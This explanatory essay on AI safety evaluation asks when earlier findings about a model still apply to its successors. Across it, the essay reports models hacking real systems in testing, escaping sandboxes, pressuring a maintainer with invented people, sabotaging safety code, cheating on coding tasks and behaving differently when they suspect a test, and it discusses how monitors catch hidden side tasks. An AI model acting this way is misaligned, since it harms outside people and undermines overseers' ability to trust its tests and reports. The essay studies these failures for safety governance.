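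Later work made the effect look easier to cause and to reverse. In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or dangerous sports advice, and saw the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. The same month, OpenAI researchers reported that training on a few hundred good examples could undo it.

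The experiment closest to Heron's problem came from Anthropic in November 2025. Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real training environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When given work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in longer tasks. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

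These experiments used unusually narrow or deliberately bad training, and most fine-tuning has no such effect. They still matter for both of the Heron developer's claims. If Heron 1 learned to cheat from lax grading, it may also have picked up other bad habits. Stricter grading of programming jobs might remove the cheating but leave those habits, and a developer that measures only cheating would miss them.

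### Claude Mythos 5 and its successors

In June 2026, Anthropic judged the behaviour of Mythos 5 roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of all the company's other earlier models. But it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals.

Over the following weeks, this turned out to be a serious understatement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July, using seven models. It deliberately switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious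 code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI itself carried over a favourable finding about behaviour. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its instructions also did not forbid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

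Anthropic's own investigation covered four other incidents, in which models reached real systems because of a faulty test setup. Anthropic considered the one with Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses the term "recklessness" for the willingness to do harm to finish a task. It concedes that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

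In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The July argument for Opus 5 compared it with Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, and relied on Fable 5's favourable rating. Opus 5 did behave better, as the argument claimed, but Fable 5's rating did not hold up, and Anthropic raised it in August.

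The strongest claim that a model no longer has the fault concerns Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

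Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described what is almost certainly the same test. The model gets a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built on 26 flawed sandboxes, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The tasks never tell the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use what is outside.

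The drop from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. Even if the scenarios were so closely related that the test amounted to only 26 independent ones, the difference would be about three and a half standard errors. Mythos 5.2 would have to do more than 12 times as much damage per lapse to cancel out the improvement. This is possible for a more capable model, but the results contain no evidence of it.

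Siren separately measures whether a model reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable grounds to think it is allowed to. On the last measure, Mythos 5 scored 25.8%, Mythos 5.1 scored 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models scored between 0.6% and 1.6%. But these newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 seems to have largely stopped misusing what it finds, so the earlier finding about misuse may no longer apply to it, but anyone running the model should still assume that it will try to reach outside the sandbox.

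### When the model suspects a test

Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

Anthropic also looked for cases where a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. It examined its models' internal activity during simulated conversations and counted the conversations in which a model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes rates of 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates in which direction, or by how much, this awareness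 changed the model's behaviour.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share $a$ of the scenarios as tests and, in the worst case, never misbehaves in those. If its overall rate of misbehaviour is $r$, its rate in the remaining scenarios is

$$r_{\text{unrecognised}} = \frac{r}{1-a}.$$

With $r = 3.1\%$ and $a = 43\%$, the result is 5.4%, far below Mythos 5's 39%. To hide a rate of 39%, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios and behave perfectly in all of them. But the 43% comes from a different test and covers only cases where the graders could connect the suspicion to a choice, so the share in Siren could be higher. The scenarios a model fails to recognise may also be less tempting. Test awareness is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 3.1%, but a weaker reason to doubt that Mythos 5.2 improved at all.

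A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. On a real network they might hold back, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

Developers can measure how a model's suspicion that a scenario is fake affects its behaviour by running the same scenario with more and less evidence that it is real. Anthropic did this with the record of the Mythos 5 incident. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. If Mythos 5.2 misused outside resources in about 3% of scenarios however realistic they looked, its suspicions would matter much less.

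### Turning a lower rate into an exemption

A lower score on one test justifies testing the claim further. Combined with several other kinds of evidence, it could be a good reason to drop a safeguard.

Fresh scenarios matter because developers use test results to decide what to fix. Anthropic now runs Siren before each release to help decide which behaviours to address. That is sensible, but if it then trains against those behaviours, a better score may partly reflect practice on this kind of scenario. ODCV-Bench has a similar problem because its scenarios are public and future models may train on them. Heron 2's developer could ask people who weren't involved in the training to write new programming jobs with new opportunities to cheat.

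Anthropic doesn't know exactly why its newest models do better on Siren. 杨 reports that the company suspects training on respecting boundaries but has not ruled out other factors. It has gone further in studying biased reasoning. It found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training, but biased reasoning fell on a test kept separate from training when it added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning. An experiment like this is much better evidence than a plausible story. The Heron developer could train one copy of the model with the old grading and another with the new, keep everything else the same, and see whether only the first one cheats. Without an explanation for the improvement, the developer can't tell whether the next round of training will undo it.

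Real use provides evidence that no test can, but a new model has no such evidence at release. If the developer keeps the approvals for Heron 2's first month, it can collect this evidence by recording every command that a person rejects, which shows what the model would have done without the approvals. If people checked 3,000 typical jobs and found no cheating, the upper limit on its rate would be about 0.1%, compared with Heron 1's 3%. This depends on people noticing when Heron 2 cheats, so the developer should have experts recheck a sample of the jobs.

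A search of old records can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million records, including training runs and many other tests, found nothing else as serious. A developer that reports no incidents should therefore also report how many records it searched and how well its search finds known incidents.

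Outsiders could repeat the AISI exercise that exposed the fault. If Mythos 5.2 still took unsanctioned action in nine of every 43 runs, it would have only about a 1 in 24,000 chance of completing 43 independent runs without doing so. Even a replication this small would therefore be informative, although a clean result would still allow a rate of up to about 7%. However, AISI's runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed.

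AISI can't simply repeat the exercise either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and it shouldn't be restored just to find out whether a new model attacks strangers. A replication needs a convincing imitation of the internet, which again raises the problem of test awareness. Anthropic's October assessment came out alongside an independent report, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents Anthropic found. Both concern models that misbehaved, so they strengthen the adverse finding about Mythos 5 but don't show that Mythos 5.2 should be exempt from it.

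The effort a safeguard takes also matters. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. With all of Anthropic's measures combined, including an automatic check on each action, Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 0.1% of scenarios, according to 杨. That is lower than the rate for any of the newer models without these measures. An operator would gain more by adding them to the old model than by switching to the new one without them, so there is little reason to exempt Mythos 5.2. Heron's approvals take much more effort. The developer might do better to replace most of them with automatic checks than to argue that Heron 2 needs no supervision.

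### Faults that several developers' models share

Sometimes a developer's earlier models have no known fault, but its competitors' models do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers disclosed these examples on the same day in August. OpenAI had its own incident that summer, the break-in at Hugging Face. Should a third developer assume that its next model might do the same?

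A finding about other models' behaviour should carry over to a new model if the fault probably comes from something their training has in common. The incidents seem to have such a cause. AISI concluded that the models were trying to complete the task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Developers widely train models by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and a model that has learned to keep trying may turn to forbidden methods when the permitted ones fail. The ODCV-Bench results also suggest a shared cause, since 11 of the 12 current models committed intentional violations to reach a target, and those 11 came from eight of the nine developers in the study.

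A simple rule of thumb, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a starting estimate. If $k$ of $n$ earlier cases had a feature, the chance that the next one has it is about

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{8+1}{9+2} \approx 82\%.$$

The rule treats developers as independent, but they use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's output. The true chance is therefore probably higher than the rule's estimate for a model trained in the usual way, while the record is weaker evidence about a model trained very differently.

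OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sudden flattery to particular changes in its training rewards. A developer that made no such changes therefore has no reason to presume the same failure, though it should still test for flattery.

A shared fault also reveals little about how often the next model will misbehave. Violation rates on ODCV-Bench ranged from zero to 62.8%. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The third developer can reasonably assume that its model has the fault and start with the matching safeguards, but it has to measure the rate itself.

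## When an earlier finding stops applying

A finding can stop applying even when no new model has come out. The developer may be serving customers a different version from the one it tested, or people may start using the same weights with new tools or more computing power. The evidence may also turn out to have been wrong from the start, in which case the developer needs to reassess every later model it cleared by comparison with the original.

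### Which version the customers get

A developer can prevent some confusion by reporting exactly what it tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up after consulting 23 experts. Developers who follow it report exactly which model versions they tested, which safety measures were active during the test, and which elicitation techniques they used. If a model scores low because it refused half the questions, the favourable finding depends on those refusals and stops applying as soon as someone finds a way around them.

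Developers who follow the checklist also state what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they decided this in advance. This gives readers some basis for judging when a finding stops applying. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can follow it perfectly and still have run a poor test.

Outsiders can rarely connect a published safety result to the model they are using. *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions covered topics such as version names, change logs and the link between safety evaluations and versions. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

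| What the company does | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version numbers or dates | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact tested version in a safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the model they reach to its evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company that names the version it tested, and it does so only partly. It ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final release, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, which is the cautious choice for a capability finding. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but programmers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested. DeepSeek kept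 the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. They used only public information, so a zero means that outsiders can't verify something, not that a company swapped its models. OpenAI presumably knows which GPT-5 it tested. Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or could be read that way, which makes it harder for outsiders to run their own tests.

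*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* gives the missing link a precise form. Let $r(i;c)$ be the system that a name $i$ leads to in circumstances $c$, such as a particular date, country or type of account. The system includes the filters, instructions and serving software as well as the weights. A claim about a tested system $s$ is "bound" to the name over a range of circumstances $C$ only if

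$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

A claim that identifies a model only by name may be true of the system someone tested, but people who use that name later can't tell whether they are using the same system.

Regulators faced this problem with xAI's Grok because nobody could reliably tell the faulty version from the repaired one. In late December 2025, reports emerged that the chatbot could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. A regulator who tested "Grok" afterwards and got no such images could not have known whether xAI had fixed the fault or the test had reached a different system. The regulator therefore could not confirm that the adverse finding applied to the new version, or safely drop it.

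Even a dated model version can run on many different setups. The same researchers sent a fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns to identify the setup behind an answer. The dated GPT-4o version from May 2024 returned 37 different codes, and the dated GPT-4.1 returned 163. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a different kind of chip, and the researchers did not test whether behaviour varied with the code. But outsiders cannot tell which changes matter, and OpenAI now lists the fingerprint field as deprecated.

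Replicate, a company that hosts models, uses a better method, identifying each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from the contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the files are identical. Developers of closed models could run their models on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the setup, though this would be expensive. Outsiders could also probe a model regularly for changes in behaviour, but a provider that recognised the probes could tune its model to pass them. As a much cheaper first step, developers could print the exact dated version in the system card.

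### The same weights under new conditions

A safety finding can stop applying when a model gets new tools, even if its weights stay the same. In the prompt injection tests that Anthropic reported for Haiku 5.5, attackers succeeded in 0.2% of cases when the model was writing code, but in 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen. Going by these tests, a customer who approved the model for programming and later let it operate a computer would face an attack success rate about 120 times as high.

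Standing instructions can also reverse a comparison between two models. Anthropic scored how well Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views. With no added instructions, it got 41.4%, slightly below Sonnet 5's 45.7%. With the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chatbot, it got 60.2%, above Sonnet 5's 52.9%. A company that writes its own instructions can't rely on either result.

More computation per answer can turn a rare success into a likely one. If a model solves a dangerous task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and the user can recognise a correct solution, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

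$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. One model's attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, a finding based on a single attempt per task should stop applying once users can easily afford 20.

Fine-tuning access and published weights are bigger changes, and OpenAI's framework can require a fresh assessment in both cases. Publishing the weights is the larger change of the two because it also lets users remove the filters and the developer's monitoring. As McCaslin and colleagues note, a decision to release weights is often irreversible, so the developer has to test beforehand under conditions that any later user could create. After the release, a finding that the filters block most dangerous requests no longer applies, but a study of a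 variant trained not to refuse may still be useful if the testers also tried fine-tuning.

A safeguard can be missing even though nobody decided to remove it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview ran for about two weeks through an access path without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The company also corrected its February rating of chemical and biological risk from very low to low because of a gap in its safeguards. The models were no more capable than before, but the company had based the rating on protection that was partly missing.

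*Silent Updates* proposes different requirements for different kinds of change. A measured shift in dangerous capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a gradual drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to tools, filters, instructions or computing budget would require only a logged disclosure within a set time. That seems lenient for a change like adding screen control, but customers would at least know when to test again. The proposed thresholds are only illustrations, and providers could learn to keep their scores steady on any fixed set of tests while behaviour changed elsewhere.

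### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's rating of alignment risk lapsed because the company lost confidence in the evidence for it. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, which it considered tolerable for a model with that level of capability but not for more capable ones. Anthropic still rated the risk from Fable 5 as very low in June, and the July argument for Opus 5 relied on that rating.

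On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the faulty test setup to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. AISI reported its separate incident on 4 August.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The true delay was longer, because the fourth incident, which Anthropic found only in August, dated from January. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed it when the company published its February risk report.

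The August report raised the rating from very low to low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides misalignment (roughly, a model's tendency to act in ways that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable) into faults it knows about, severe unknown faults that would appear in many situations, and severe unknown faults that would appear only in particular ones. The total risk is

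$$R = \sum_{i} p_i \, h_i \, u_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each kind of fault, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it exists, and $u_i$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic then argues that each product is small. Much of the argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning harm without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too.

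The August report still describes these arguments as probably strong enough for a rating of very low. Anthropic chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. This is a sound reason for changing a rating, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure of the argument should put the overall chance at

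$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{2}{100{,}000}.$$

If their confidence falls to 90%, the estimated risk rises more than fivefold, to about 11 in 100,000, although they have learned nothing new about how much harm the models would do.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but thinks the incidents weakened the argument more than Anthropic allows. Anthropic relied partly on expecting to notice seriously misaligned behaviour in its records, yet it had overlooked the internet access in its tests, and the hacking of real systems, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The objection is fair because it concerns $u_i$, the share of harm that gets past the safeguards, and an extra allowance for uncertainty doesn't fix the monitoring. Mowshowitz also objects that the report concentrates on deliberate harm, when a model can do great damage incidentally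 while pursuing an ordinary task.

Anthropic carried the new rating over to later models almost at once. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) said the company was still analysing the incidents in depth. The next day, Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1, which rated alignment risk low on the basis of the August report. The model had somewhat stronger covert abilities than its predecessors, but Anthropic did not believe this raised the risk beyond "low". It gave the same rating to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 later in September and to Haiku 5.5 in October.

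Anthropic was right to carry the doubt over, because it came from weaknesses in the company's tests and monitoring, and releasing another model doesn't fix those. To return to a "very low" rating, the company would need better methods as well as a better-behaved model. It should also mark the correction on older cards, since a customer reading the July argument for Opus 5 might otherwise not know that the rating behind it had changed.

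Anthropic relied on both the August report and its tests of hidden side tasks. In those tests, the Claude 5.5 models almost never escaped detection when the monitor could read their reasoning, but Opus 5.5 escaped far more often when the monitor couldn't. The low rating for the whole family therefore depends on monitors being able to read the reasoning and on the models continuing to write down their plans. If future training taught them to leave their plans out, Anthropic would have to reopen the finding.

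METR's criticism of the August report concerned automated research and affects a different set of findings. In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below the threshold partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The clearances of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 depend on that of Opus 5.5. If METR's later estimate of a rough doubling, mostly due to AI, is right, all four clearances lose part of their basis, because the pace of progress is a fact about the company and not about any single model. Opus 5.5's low score on the test built from staff engineering problems is separate evidence that the estimate does not affect.

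METR tracks such dependencies in its own work. Anthropic was due to revise its February report after METR had reviewed it, so METR published an original and an updated review. It promised another review if further changes in the final text materially affected its opinion.

### What survives an update

Reynolds argues that a model update reopens only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Evaluators can often reuse most of the work behind an evaluation, including the tasks, the rules for choosing cases, the reference answers and the scoring method. If the model has changed materially, they need new evidence for claims about its output.

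Reynolds gives an invented example in which a law firm uses an AI system to draft research memos. The firm fixes the exact model, database and instructions, and decides in advance that up to 3% of memos may still be defective after lawyers review them. In 200 requests about termination clauses, one reviewed memo is defective. The upper 95% bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the evidence supports using the system for such requests. When the testers add irrelevant cases to the search results, two memos are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, so it is unresolved whether the system meets the 3% limit under that condition.

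If the supplier then replaces the model, the firm can keep its list of eligible requests, its reference answers and its scoring rules. But it has no evidence about memos from the new model, so the claim about the defect rate becomes unresolved, not false. The firm can narrow what it uses the system for, or repeat the test on new requests. If the supplier won't keep a version fixed or explain what it changed, the firm may have to accept a more limited approval.

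An update to a model can also invalidate an earlier finding about the people who check its work, even if those people have not changed. Suppose that Heron 1 cheats in 3% of programming jobs and reviewers catch 90% of the cheating, so 0.3% of jobs reach customers with faulty code. Heron 2 cheats in only 1% of jobs. If reviewers still catch 90% of the cheating, the share of jobs that reach customers with faulty code falls to 0.1%. But if Heron 2 cheats more subtly and reviewers catch only half of it, that share rises to 0.5%.

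Reynolds gives the general formula. If $B$ is the model, $D$ is what it produces and $Z$ is the result after review, then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B).$$

The developer may know how often reviewers catch cheating in general, $P(Z \mid D)$, but it needs to know how often they catch this model's cheating, $P(Z \mid D, B)$. The two are equal only if reviewers respond to a given kind of output the same way whichever model produced it. The developer therefore has to measure the catch rate again, even with the same reviewers and instructions.

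### A dependency record for Heron

A developer can track this in a table. Suppose the Heron developer had biologists study Heron 2, then cleared the smaller Heron Mini by comparing it with Heron 2. The biologists used build 31 of Heron 2, but customers get build 33.

| Name | Finding | Version | Conditions | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology study | Heron 2 gives beginners no serious help towards a weapon | Heron 2, build 31 | Web search, no laboratory software, refusals trained out | Six weeks with biologists |
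| Build check | The build on sale is no better at biology than the one studied | Heron 2, builds 31 and 33 | Same prompts and tools | Biology quiz |
| Mini comparison | Heron Mini is no better at biology than Heron 2 | Heron Mini, build 8; Heron 2, build 31 | Same prompts and tools | Biology quiz |
| Mini clearance | Heron Mini gives beginners no serious help towards a weapon | Heron Mini, build 8 | As in the biology study | Biology study, Mini comparison |
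| Cheating rate | Heron 2 cheats in 1% of long programming jobs | Heron 2, build 33 | Command line only | Job records checked by experts |
| Catch rate | Reviewers catch 90% of the cheating | Heron 2, build 33 | A person approves every command | Jobs with known cheating |
| Delivered faults | Cheating leaves faulty code in 0.1% of delivered jobs | Heron 2, build 33 | Both of the above | Cheating rate, catch rate |

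When an entry fails, the developer reopens it along with everything that rests on it, directly or through other entries:

$$\text{Reopen}(x) = \{x\} \cup \bigcup_{y \text{ rests on } x} \text{Reopen}(y).$$

If someone discovers that the web search was broken during the biology study, the developer has to reopen the study and the Mini clearance. The build check and the Mini comparison may still be correct, but knowing that a model is no better than build 31 doesn't help much if nobody knows how dangerous build 31 is. The findings about cheating are unaffected.

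If the quiz turns out to be too easy to tell the models apart, the biology study still applies, but only to a build that no customer can use. The developer then has to reopen the build check, the Mini comparison and the Mini clearance. A harder quiz might restore all three without another six weeks of work.

A product decision, like a mistake, can make an earlier finding stop applying. If the developer connects Heron 2 to laboratory equipment, the biology study no longer covers that product, though it still covers Heron 2 without the equipment. If reviewers start to approve only a sample of commands, the catch rate and the figure for delivered faults no longer apply. The cheating rate may also stop applying if Heron 2 can tell which commands a person will see.

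The record also shows where a little extra evidence would help most. A short study of Heron Mini by biologists would give it a finding of its own, so a later problem with Heron 2 would no longer put both models in doubt. Without one, the developer might have to redo much of the work under a deadline, such as the six months the EU's code allows when a reference model stops qualifying.

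## Who should have to prove that a model is the same or different

A dependency record shows which findings are in doubt, but the developer still has to decide what to do about them when there is no new evidence. When Heron 2 was new, nobody had repeated the six-week biology study on it or counted how often it cheated. The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof, because if that side supplies no evidence, the other side's view stands.

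### Three defaults

A regulator could require the developer to show that Heron 2 is like Heron 1 before any old finding carries over. The EU's test for "similarly safe or safer" models works roughly this way. Alternatively, the regulator could presume that the models are alike until someone gives a reason to doubt it, as OpenAI does for models derived from one it rated below High. Or it could leave the decision to the developer, which is how Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly more capable". If nobody supplies any evidence, the Heron findings fare very differently:

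| Default | Favourable finding on biology | Adverse finding on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show likeness | Lapses, so the biologists return | Lapses too, unless another rule keeps the approvals |
| Likeness is presumed | Stands, so there is no new study | Stands, so the approvals stay |
| The developer decides | Stands if the developer wants it to | Lapses if the developer wants it to |

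Presuming that Heron 2 is like Heron 1 is cautious about cheating but lax about biology, and requiring proof that they are alike can have the opposite effect. A regulator that wants caution in both cases should put the burden of proof on whoever wants less testing or fewer safeguards. The Heron developer would then have to show that Heron 2 is like Heron 1 in biology and unlike it in cheating.

The developer can also supply the evidence more easily, because it has the weights, the training records and both models, while an outside biologist has only a chat window and perhaps a published system card. But some tests are not worth the time and money they take.

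### When a new test is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that the old favourable finding fails for the new model, $q$ the chance that a test would show this if it were true, and $L$ the loss that the developer could then prevent. If $C$ is the cost of the test, including the delay, the developer should retest when

$$p \times q \times L > C.$$

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI counts a risk as severe from about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. With $L$ at $1 billion, a 1% chance that the finding fails and a test that would catch half of such failures,

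$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$5{,}000{,}000.$$

The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $5 million. Suppose the biology study costs $2 million and each week of delay costs the Heron developer $500,000 in sales (both figures are invented). A six-week delay would then bring the total to $5 million. The developer could bring it below that by releasing Heron 2 to a few vetted customers while the biologists work. Because a test can also raise a false alarm, $C$ must include the expected cost of needless safeguards.

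The formula also shows how little a weak test achieves. After a clean result, the chance that the old finding is wrong falls only to

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

If the study has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous improvement ($q$ = 50%), a clean result lowers the probability of such an improvement from 1% to about 0.5%. If the biology quiz would catch one only one time in fifty, a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.98%. The quiz may take so little effort that it is worth running anyway, but passing it is hardly a reason to cancel the study.

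Nobody knows $p$ precisely. A developer that estimates it at 0.1% should spend up to $500,000, while a biosecurity researcher who estimates it at 5% would want to spend up to $25 million. If the evidence can't show whose estimate is closer, the choice between them depends on who has the burden of proof.

The developer also doesn't bear the whole loss. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost it 5% of $L$, it gains from the test only if the test costs less than $250,000. A conscientious developer may spend more, and several have. Still, a rule that leaves the decision to the developer works only if it regularly spends its own money to prevent losses that fall mostly on other people.

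### Why an adverse finding should be harder to escape

People have already seen Heron 1 cheat. Before anyone measures Heron 2, a fair observer might therefore give it an even chance of still cheating, compared with a 1% chance that it has become dangerous in biology. For the same $q$ and $L$, a test for cheating is then worth fifty times as much as a test for biological danger. (A cheating programmer would rarely cause a billion dollars in damage, so the actual sums would be smaller.)

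Waiting for the result costs less, too. The biology study can hold up the release, but customers can use Heron 2 with approvals in place while testers look for cheating. Suppose that the approvals cost customers $1 million a month in lost time, and that cheating at the old rate would cost them $10 million a month without approvals. If $r$ is the chance that the model still cheats at that rate, the developer should drop the approvals only when

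$$r \times \$10 \text{ million} < \$1 \text{ million},$$

so $r$ has to fall below 10%. To get there from 50%, the developer needs evidence that is nine times as likely if the cheating has stopped as if it hasn't. If the only possibilities are the old 3% rate and no cheating at all, 73 clean jobs are enough, because $0.97^{73} \approx 1/9$. A partial improvement would take more jobs to confirm, and the testers have to be able to recognise cheating. But the burden is light compared with six weeks of work by biologists.

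The developer also discovers unnecessary approvals sooner than missing ones. Customers complain about approvals that Heron 2 doesn't need, and the record of approved commands confirms that they are right. But if the developer drops approvals that Heron 2 does need, faulty code may spread for months before anyone traces it to the model.

Regulators of older technologies have tried versions of all three defaults, and each has gone wrong at least once.

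### Medical devices: proving likeness instead of safety

Since 1976, the makers of most US medical devices that need review have had to show only that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must submit data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The maker has the burden of proof, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on each claim before the device goes on sale. The EU's AI Office does not have to rule on claims of equivalence before a model goes on sale.

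In July 2008, the FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that by 2010 about 13% of patients with the implant in the registry for England and Wales had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips. DePuy recalled the product worldwide in 2010. According to *Living with a recalled implant*, about 93,000 patients had received one of the two versions of the ASR hip.

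Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of the ASR XL through 95 devices and more than five decades. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976, which had long been off the market because so many patients needed repeat surgery. Under *FDA action on a premarket notification*, a section of the federal code, a discontinued device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated.

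DePuy also used what critics call a split predicate. The metal surfaces, the design of the joint and the large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that failed parts from hips of this type had worn more than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted.

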